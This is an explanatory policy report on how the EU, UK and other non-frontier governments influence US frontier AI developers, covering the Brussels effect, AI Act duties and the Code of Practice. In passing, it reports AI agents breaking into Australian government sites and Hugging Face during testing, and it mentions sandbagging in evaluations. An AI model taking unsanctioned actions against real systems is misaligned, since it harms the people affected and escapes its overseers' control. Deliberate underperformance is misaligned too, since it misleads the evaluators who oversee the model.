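# How governments outside the AI frontier influence US frontier AI developers

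## Who builds frontier AI, and who else tries to govern it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few US companies build nearly all of them. These frontier developers answer first to the US government and to the states where they have offices, above all California. But their customers live all over the world, and so do the people a faulty or misused model can hurt, so other governments have tried to influence how these companies build, test and release their models. The European Union does this mainly by law and the United Kingdom mainly by testing models, while most other countries are still working out what they can do.

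A national rule about AI products on sale might not cover what a foreign company's models do during development, as an incident in Australia illustrates. In June 2026, models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got into Australian government websites without authorisation while the company was training and evaluating them. One of the sites was a portal for medical statistics. Reuters reported in *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had given no notice until 10 September, and said Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its own review found no access to patient records, only to aggregate statistics and internal file names, and it said the models had been trying to look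 up answers.

### The developers and the governments around them

In late 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco, and Google, in Mountain View, with Meta and a few others behind them. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models' abilities on a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The United States and China together hold about ninety per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), which draws on an index by the think tank Center for a New American Security. All fifty top-ranked models also come from these two countries.

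Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's models, is harder to place because its headquarters are in London. DeepMind was founded there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The British government has the same authority over it as over any other London employer, but its owner is American. The UK is therefore a non-frontier jurisdiction, like the EU, Canada and South Korea, meaning that few or none of the leading models originate there and its government does not control the companies that make them.

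Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats them as borderline cases. It uses the threshold in a 2025 California law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and outside estimates put both companies below it. Epoch AI counts 45 large-scale models from the EU and 42 from the UK, but large models are not necessarily leading ones, and any such count depends on which country Google DeepMind is assigned to.

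Chinese developers present foreign governments with another problem because many of their models are open-weight, meaning the company publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that such models are easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. The leading US companies mostly sell access to models that stay on servers they control. Foreign governments have some leverage over them because the companies have foreign revenue to lose.

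The EU's main instrument is the AI Act of 2024, a binding law that sets duties for companies offering general-purpose AI models on the EU market. These models can do many different tasks, and others can build them into their own products. The law also applies to foreign companies. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) names OpenAI among those with obligations under it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The UK has no comparable law, but its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models with the developers' consent, often before release.

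AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The federal government has mostly relied on the companies' own promises. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will monitor them.

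That leaves room for others to regulate, but few have passed binding rules. Schwab and colleagues mapped the relevant provisions in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the study's four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to evaluate their models.

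### Leverage, authority and persuasion

Extraterritorial leverage is a government's ability to change what a company does outside that government's territory. It differs from domestic legal authority, which lets any state forbid its hospitals to use a certain model, prosecute a resident who commits fraud with one, or investigate a break-in on a government website. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate models while they run, a national regulator has direct authority over users and deployers only inside its territory, and it binds foreign providers only when they sell or operate there.

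Governments gain leverage when the effects of that authority cross their borders. Suppose the EU requires a safety test for any AI model sold in Europe. Its authority covers only the European sale. But if the company runs the test in California on the one model it sells everywhere, and fixes the problems it finds, the EU has also changed the product sold in Texas and Japan, where it has no authority. The best-known version of this mechanism is the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread because the EU market is so large.

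Diplomatic persuasion also aims to influence conduct abroad, but the company can refuse with little consequence. Examples include Albanese's complaint to Altman and the summits at which companies signed voluntary safety commitments. To have leverage, a government needs something the company wants, such as customers, permission to sell, or expertise the company lacks.

Britain's AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The paper also credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and developers have their own reasons to want that service. Whether this gives AISI leverage depends on what the companies did with the findings.

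Dependence on foreign AI can also weaken a government's leverage over developers. Almost every state apart from the United States and China gets frontier AI through foreign programming interfaces and cloud services, and *Sovereign by necessity* treats the events of 2026 as proof that this access can be revoked. The fear of losing it already shapes policy. In early December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law on independent testing of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that rules made by Britain alone could restrict its access to technology from overseas. When a mid-sized economy threatens to close its market to a developer, its own businesses may well have more to lose than the developer does.

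### The four stages of a model's life

How much a foreign government can influence a model depends heavily on which of four stages the model is in. Control over market access gives the government much more influence at some stages than at others.

| Stage | What happens | Reach of a foreign government through its market |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company computes the model from data, then tunes and tests it | Indirect: conditions on a later sale |
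| Internal use | The company's own staff and systems put the model to work | Doubtful, and none if the company never sells the model there |
| Release | The company offers the model to outsiders, as a service or a download | Direct: terms of entry, fines, exclusion |
| Customer use | People and businesses run the model or build products on it | Direct, but only for use inside the territory |

Training determines most of what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. A government that wants to prevent the harm at its source has to influence training and safety tuning done in another country.

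EU law tries to influence how AI models are developed by regulating their later sale. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, commits developers of the most advanced models to assess risks at set points during development. But a developer sends the AI Office its report on a model's safety when it releases the model or shortly afterwards, when training is already over.

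Governments outside the frontier have the least influence over how developers use models internally. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic has described substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before its release. A company might also never release a model. Researchers worry most about the use of models for AI research, because if a model helps design and train its successors, capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or audit them.

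Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers companies' internal use of their own AI systems. One argument for coverage is that a company "puts into service" a system that it runs for itself, and another is that people in the EU may use what the system produces. The Act's exemptions for scientific research and for testing and development before a product reaches the market count against coverage. California, where most of the developers are, passed a law in 2025 that expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

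The gap matters more than it did a few years ago. Risks now emerge earlier, during development, according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Australian breach was one such case, and it was not isolated. In July 2026 AISI and two developers published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use among ten gaps in the British framework.

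A foreign government has the most leverage over a company at release, when the company needs its permission to do business. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and in extreme cases the AI Office can call for a model's removal from the market. With open-weight models, this leverage lasts only until publication, because no one can recall the copies.

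A government has many ways to regulate a model once customers are using it. *Beyond Training* examines twenty mechanisms for governing models as they run and judges that a single jurisdiction could use sixteen of them. It could directly mandate seven of those sixteen, including output filters, rate limits, request tracing and an off-switch. Most existing rules apply at this stage, to the businesses and platforms that deploy AI.

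Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power AI regulation whose case Schwab and colleagues summarise, argues that governments outside the frontier should concentrate on governing how people deploy the models. He thinks attempts to constrain frontier development through domestic law were always marginal and have become counterproductive. But a government that follows his advice gives up on addressing risks that arise before a model is deployed.

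### Three levels of influence

A company's response to a foreign government can range from filling in a form to redesigning a model, so it helps to sort the evidence into three levels.

The lowest is information, where the company tells a government something it would otherwise have kept to itself, for instance by filing documents, reporting an incident or letting officials test a model. The company may change nothing else about its conduct. Information can still matter a good deal, because a regulator cannot object to a risk it has never heard of, and testers who find a flaw give the company a reason to fix it.

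Regional change comes next, where the company alters, delays or withholds a product in one region. This shows that the government has authority at home and that the company takes it seriously. It does not show much extraterritorial leverage, since customers elsewhere get the same product as before. It may even be a sign that leverage has failed, if the company found it cheaper to treat one market differently than to change the model.

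Global change, the highest level, means the company changes how it trains models, what safeguards it builds in or when it releases them, and does so everywhere. The levels measure how widely an effect applies, which is a poor guide to its importance. For example, a new paragraph in a worldwide safety policy counts as a global change, but it is trivial if nobody acts on it.

Global change is also the hardest level to prove, because a company may already have been moving toward the same practice. Prović observes that the safety framework the Code requires mirrors policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had drawn up before the Code existed, though the Code adds detail. A developer that publishes such a framework today may be complying with the Code, complying with California law, or following its own earlier plans. A practice would be more convincing evidence if it began when the foreign rule took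 effect, no domestic law required it, and competitors outside the rule's reach did not adopt it.

OpenAI's response to Australia would not pass that test. The Australian government received information, but about three months late. OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards, which would count as global change if they cover all of its training and testing. But its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, that summer, which gave the company enough reason to tighten its controls even if Australia had said nothing.

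## How market access can change a foreign company's behaviour

A company loses little by ignoring a complaint like Albanese's, but much more by losing a large market. If it wants to stay in that market, it has to take the rules there seriously, and it may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described this mechanism in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*.

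The Brussels effect has two forms. In the de facto effect, a company applies EU rules to its products worldwide although only the EU requires it. In the de jure effect, another legislature adopts rules modelled on those of the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes how the de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect. For example, a multinational that already met an EU standard in Brazil would have higher costs there than a local competitor that ignored it, and so would have a reason to lobby Brazil to impose the standard on everyone. This has often happened with American and Californian rules, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU example, a scheme for environmental management. Legislatures may also copy EU law because they expect it to be well made, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, or because trade with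 the EU depends on it.

### Bradford's five conditions

According to Bradford, the Brussels effect requires a government with a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away (inelastic targets), and the company must find it hard to treat one region differently from the rest (non-divisibility). Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

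The EU's market is large but not dominant. It has 450 million consumers, and Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of worldwide AI spending at 5 to 20 per cent. Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain together had 15 per cent of ChatGPT's users, according to a Deutsche Bank analysis that Fortune (2025) reported. But user numbers are a poor guide to revenue. Almost 90 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Foreign users tend to bring in far less revenue. Pinterest, for example, earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. European businesses are probably worth more to OpenAI than this suggests. Its business subscriptions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew sixfold in a year, with much of the growth in Europe, according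 to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Europe Business Growing Even As Bloc Shuns US Tech* (2025).

Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU highly on both. Workable rules for frontier AI are hard to write, however. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, notes that methods for evaluating models are advancing faster than the formal standards that would make results comparable, and that qualified evaluators are scarce.

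An EU rule can change how companies behave elsewhere only if it demands something that other governments do not. California's 2025 law already covers catastrophic risks from internal use of models, so the EU can add little there. It can add more through mandatory evaluation, which no other jurisdiction in the survey by Schwab and colleagues requires.

Consumers are the classic inelastic target of regulation, since hardly anyone will leave Europe to use an unregulated chatbot. US developers also have little production to move out of Europe, because they train their models mostly in the United States. But Siegmann and Anderljung add that customers can respond without moving. If complying with EU rules makes a product worse or more expensive, buyers outside the EU may switch to a competitor, which gives the company a reason to keep selling them the original version. Companies can also delay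 launching products in Europe.

Non-divisibility is the condition that determines whether a company complies worldwide or offers a separate European product. It is the hardest condition to judge for frontier AI, because it can hold for one duty and not for another.

### The company's choice

Siegmann and Anderljung divide the company's problem into two decisions. It decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU-compliant product elsewhere too. A simple model can also include the option of breaking the rules and risking punishment. It needs seven quantities:

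- R is the company's profit from the EU.
- C is the basic cost of compliance.
- D is the extra cost of a separate EU version, including a second line of development and a way to tell European customers apart.
- W is the extra cost of applying the rule worldwide, including sales lost to customers who preferred the old product.
- F is the fine, and p is its probability.
- q is the probability of losing access to the EU market.

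The table shows three cases with invented figures, in billions. In all three, R = 3, C = 0.05, F = 1.5 and q = 0.02. The best payoff in each is in bold.

| Choice | Payoff | Separate version expensive (D = 0.4, W = 0.1, p = 0.1) | Separate version cheap (D = 0.1, W = 0.5, p = 0.1) | Fine unlikely (D = 0.4, W = 0.1, p = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the EU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comply worldwide | R − C − W | **2.85** | 2.45 | 2.85 |
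| Comply in the EU only | R − C − D | 2.55 | **2.85** | 2.55 |
| Defy the rule | R − pF − qR | 2.79 | 2.79 | **2.91** |

In the first case, the company complies worldwide because a separate European version would cost four times as much as changing the product everywhere. When the separate version becomes cheap and the worldwide change expensive, the company changes the product only in Europe. In the last case, complying worldwide still yields 2.85, but the fine has become so unlikely that not complying yields more.

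The company chooses between worldwide and EU-only compliance by comparing D with W. R and C don't affect that choice. Market size matters because it makes defiance riskier. Compliance is better than defiance when C plus the smaller of D and W is less than pF + qR. In the first case those sums are 0.15 and 0.21, so the company complies, but defiance becomes the better choice if p falls below 6 per cent. If R were 10 instead of 3, the company would comply even with p at 2 per cent, because the expected loss from losing the market, qR, would be 0.2, which is already more than the 0.15 cost of complying.

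Leaving is never the best choice with these figures. Even a company certain to pay the fine would keep 1.44 by staying, so a threat to quit Europe would probably be a bluff. The model is crude. It covers only one period, although a company that pays a fine usually still has to comply afterwards. It also leaves out delayed launches, damage to reputation and US retaliation, which could make the EU more reluctant to impose fines.

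Real values for R are hard to find. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed for a stock market listing with its *Form S-1* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue at $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, gives the share of 2025 revenue from outside the United States as about a third. That is about $1.5 billion from all foreign countries, so revenue from the EU was lower.

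Anthropic's profit from Europe is harder still to estimate. The company had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 (Deutscher, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth*). It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss again in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). For a decision about leaving Europe, overall losses matter less than what European sales bring in beyond the cost of serving those customers, because the company has to pay for training either way.

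The AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be about $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but about $2 billion on a year of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Paperwork costs far less. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system under the draft Act, which Anthropic now earns in a few minutes, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Delays and changes to the model itself are likely to cost a developer far more than paperwork.

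### Which duties a company can confine to Europe

A developer designs a model, gathers data, trains the model, adjusts it with further training, tests it and offers it through an app or programming interface. To make a separate European version, the company has to split this process at one of these steps. Siegmann and Anderljung call a split near the beginning "early forking", and it is expensive because the company has to repeat every later step.

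A foreign rule can change the model a company sells everywhere, mainly because training is a large cost that the company pays once and spreads over all its customers. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, and the computing power used for leading models had been doubling about every six months since 2010. A rule that requires different training data, or more reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, might force the company to train a new model. Most companies would not want to pay to train two models, so they would probably sell the compliant one everywhere unless it was noticeably worse.

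Changes near the end of the process are much easier to confine to one region. Tesla limited its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An AI company can likewise add a notice that the user is talking to a machine, filter certain answers or switch off a feature, and do so only for European internet addresses. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the cost of identifying European customers to be low.

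Companies can often comply with a rule either by changing the model itself or by changing only what users in one market receive. If the EU banned a certain kind of output, a developer could retrain the model to stop producing it, or leave the model alone and block the output in Europe. In 2022 it was unclear how much developers could achieve with filters and additional training. The better these methods work, the less a rule about outputs will affect the rest of the world.

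Safety tests are different because their results describe the model wherever the company sells it. Once the company has paid for a test to satisfy the EU, using the results elsewhere costs almost nothing. Whether American users benefit depends on what the test finds and whether the company fixes it. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that US courts could add pressure to fix faults, since a company that finds one in Europe has good reason to believe it also exists in the US. They also warn that companies might separate their European products and risk teams so that findings in Europe do not apply elsewhere.

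Some duties are expensive to extend to other markets because they need more staff as the number of users grows. Content moderation is one example. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators, according to one 2021 report. If EU law required similar human oversight of AI, a company would have good reason to provide it only in Europe. The EU can also weaken its influence by requiring local data, because a model trained specifically for European conditions is a separate product from the start.

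### What Siegmann and Anderljung predicted

Siegmann and Anderljung published their predictions in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. They worked from the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models. They expected the de facto effect to be strongest for large US technology companies selling what the draft called "high-risk" systems, which made up an estimated 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market.

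Medical devices were their clearest case, because manufacturers tend to sell one product worldwide and repeating the studies that prove its safety would be very expensive. They also thought an effect was plausible for software that manages workers, some legal technology and some systems that identify or categorise people by their physical features. They expected little effect on credit scoring or government uses of AI, because those markets are mostly regional.

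They thought the duties most likely to spread were those on risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company that sets up a risk management system for Europe can use it elsewhere at little extra cost, and few customers will object to better documentation. They expected bans to have little effect elsewhere, since a company can just keep the banned product out of Europe. Labelling chatbots would be cheap whether a company did it everywhere or only in Europe, so the spread of labels would depend on whether customers saw them as a sign of honesty.

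They considered an effect likely for some general-purpose models, depending on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the final law covered such models, and whether compliance required developers to create a separate version early in development. Developers could also comply because business customers insisted on it or because it improved their reputation. But they could easily avoid the requirements by forbidding risky uses. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 already barred applications that helped decide who got credit, a job or housing.

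The final law covers general-purpose models and requires developers of the most capable ones to provide evaluations, documentation and incident reports. These duties are close to the ones Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to spread. But their forecast was mainly about finished products such as medical devices, so it offers only indirect support for a Brussels effect on how companies train frontier models.

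They also expected other governments to copy EU rules (a de jure effect), especially in countries that trade heavily with the EU. They thought China was more likely to do this than the US federal government, and that EU rules would most plausibly enter American law through California.

### What companies did under the GDPR

Much of the confidence in a Brussels effect for AI comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018. Jeremy Colvin measured part of its spread in a 2019 undergraduate thesis at Princeton by checking whether popular websites offered users in the United States two rights that the GDPR gives people in the EU: to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung report that he found 58 per cent offered both.

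That is a lot for rights that no federal law required. It is also evidence about costs, since websites could have offered these rights only to visitors from Europe. Many companies evidently decided that a single policy for everyone was simpler, or that refusing Americans would look bad. In the model's terms, W was low enough that even a modest D was worth avoiding.

But the figure comes from a single point in time, so it does not show how many of these websites offered the same rights before the GDPR. Some companies may also have been preparing for the privacy law that California passed in 2018, which included similar rights. The GDPR partly inspired that law, so the two influences are difficult to separate. Websites that offer these rights may not honour them. And although the GDPR is the EU law that people cite most often as proof of the Brussels effect, 42 per cent of the websites did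 not offer both rights.

The largest companies seem to have gone further. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, draws on Bradford's work to argue that companies such as Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards globally. Google and Facebook also applied the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung think this is easier in a market with a few large companies, because if all of them adopt the same rule, none falls behind its competitors. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete hard on capability, and one could gain by not adopting a rule the others follow.

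### The case for a weaker effect in AI

Crum summarises several critics who doubt that AI will follow the pattern of the GDPR. Alex Engler expected the AI Act to affect companies worldwide, but thought many would find ways around it, separate their European operations or successfully resist strict enforcement. Ugo Pagallo pointed to ambiguities in the Act and argued that the technology could quickly outpace it. Asress Gikay thought that excessive regulation would drive innovation out of Europe, which would eventually make the EU's market less valuable to developers. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued instead that the Act's spread could do harm, because it relies on product safety law, which is a poor way to protect fundamental rights.

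Crum proposes another way to think about the Act, using Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. In this account, governments face a common problem without knowing which policies will work, so each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems useful. The EU and other governments influence each other equally, and no single government sets the rules. Rules may converge over time, or remain different where circumstances differ.

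Crum gives three reasons why AI fits this account better than earlier digital technology did. Its risks are far less certain than familiar problems such as privacy breaches. Companies may want regulation because it helps customers trust their products. And unlike much of the internet, the AI market may not end up dominated by a few large companies. Crum also finds the Act procedural and open-ended, as one would expect from a government that is still learning.

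The argument about uncertainty is persuasive, because a company cannot easily adopt a European standard worldwide if nobody yet knows what the standard requires. But the point about trust seems to favour worldwide adoption. If customers outside Europe prefer compliant products, worldwide compliance costs less or even pays for itself, and Bradford has made this argument for the Brussels effect. The point about market structure may hold for AI products in general, but a few US companies still build nearly all frontier models.

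Politics has also become less favourable to the EU. Crum notes that the second Trump administration has pushed back against European digital rules, and that by 2025 the Commission was considering a pause in implementing the Act. In the model, this lowers p, and a company that expects the EU to hesitate has less reason to comply anywhere.

Christoph replies that EU rules could spread with less reliance on fines, because producing one set of evaluations and documents is cheaper than producing a different set for every government. If the AI Office required a standard summary of each evaluation, including the version tested and the testers' access and methods, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use it without ordering another test. Without a standard format, each government would invent its own template. Christoph thinks this would work best in countries that import AI, since countries with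 their own AI industry may prefer to build up domestic testing, even if it costs more.

This is a more modest claim than Bradford's, since a report can circulate worldwide without anyone changing the model it describes. It also fits Crum's account, because a common format lets governments compare results and still set different rules. Companies can influence the EU as well, since the safety framework in the EU's Code resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. Applying such a rule worldwide requires almost nothing new of those companies.

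## What EU law asks of frontier AI developers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines. The duties apply to a foreign company once it places a model on the EU market.

A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies it there in the course of business, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples such as selling access through a programming interface or a cloud service, uploading the model for download, or building it into a chatbot or phone app. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

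A developer can also come under the Act even if it has no European customers. Suppose a company in Singapore builds a legal assistant on an American model and sells it in Germany. The Commission treats the American developer as the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU. If it has, the duties fall on the Singaporean company, which would struggle to meet them because it did not train the model.

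The European Commission also considers a model to be placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Act makes an exception for purely internal use, but models with systemic risk do not qualify for it, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. The limit on the exception strengthens the case that it does, but the exemption for research and development is still an argument against it.

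A foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before selling there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the AI Act. Friedl (2025) notes that the GDPR and the EU's rules on medical devices contain similar requirements. The representative gives the regulator a contact in the EU, but the engineers and most of the evidence remain in California.

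### The dispute over copyright

The Act also requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to extract data from them, unless the owner has opted out. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the Act's requirement applies wherever the model was trained, as long as the developer places it on the EU market.

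If the claim holds, the EU has a good deal of leverage. A developer that leaves a French newspaper out of its training data to satisfy EU law is unlikely to train a second model on it for customers elsewhere.

Lawyers who dispute the claim point out that copyright is territorial. US law governs copying on a server in California, and developers there argue that it permits training as fair use. On this view, copying done entirely outside Europe does not break EU copyright law, so a policy for complying with that law need not cover it. They add that the claim appears only in recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a law, but recitals cannot add duties that are not in its articles, and Article 53 does not mention training abroad.

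Defenders of the claim reply that the Act only sets a condition for selling a product. The EU similarly refuses beef from cattle raised with growth hormones, wherever the farm is, without making the farming illegal in other countries. They can also note that Article 53 expressly requires developers to identify and respect opt-outs, and that this requirement would achieve little if it covered only training in Europe. This reading is probably closer to what the legislators wanted. But even if the Court of Justice agrees, the newspaper would not gain a right to sue in Europe over copying in California. The Commission could act against the developer only for having an inadequate policy.

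### The two tiers of duties

Article 53 covers every general-purpose model. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and give these records to the AI Office on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The 2026 law that amended the Act left these duties unchanged, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*.

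Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to meet the two documentation duties or appoint a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission does not count a licence as free and open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users.

The Commission set an indicative threshold for general-purpose models because the Act does not specify how large they must be. A model normally counts if it was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. The Commission had first proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the figure after finding that the smaller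 models among its examples were research projects by universities and non-profits. The higher threshold still covers far more than frontier models. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it by July 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission designate models below the EU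 threshold, and change it as technology advances. A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but its safeguards do not count as grounds because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk.

For many language models, a rule of thumb in the guidelines gives the amount of computation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

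Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The model is well above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 per cent, and even a figure 30 per cent lower would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text would take 7.2 × 10²³, so only Article 53 would apply.

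Companies can also calculate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. At 40 per cent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 16,000 chips would need about 65 days to train the larger model. The total for the systemic-risk threshold must include the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating any private synthetic training data, even data the company threw away. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

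A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training will cross 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Companies plan their computing well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before release, although it has no power to approve or forbid the run.

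### Transparency and copyright in the Code

Articles 53 and 55 leave much of the detail open. The Code of Practice fills it in with three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

Under the transparency chapter, companies fill in a standard form for each model, covering its design, training method, data sources, intended uses and energy consumption. They must keep the form up to date and store it for ten years. If a company building on the model requests the relevant parts, the developer must normally provide them within 14 days. Most of the form describes work the developer has already done, so filling it in is unlikely to change the model.

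According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the copyright chapter bars signatories from getting around paywalls when they collect text from the web, and requires them to skip sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what automated visitors may copy. In addition, they must limit the risk that a model reproduces protected works, and give copyright holders a way to complain. The rules on collecting text are the hardest of these to confine to Europe.

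### One model's route through the safety chapter

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A company with a 400-billion-parameter model like the one above would meet them in roughly this order.

The first requirement is a safety framework, which explains how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. For each main risk, the framework defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It describes the safeguards that each tier will require. It also includes a forecast of when the company's models will reach the next tier.

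The framework must also assign responsibility for risk. A developer can satisfy this rule, for example, by giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development. Because the rule was unclear, in October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis and checklist, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

During training, the company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as whenever the computation used passes a certain amount. It must complete a full assessment before release. The company must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights or democratic processes,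 and write scenarios of how each harm could happen.

Testers then evaluate the model. They must try to draw out everything it can do, using at least the skills and tools a likely attacker would have, and guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. They need enough time, at least 20 business days for most systemic risks, and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Afterward, the company estimates how likely and severe each harm is, in numbers or in words.

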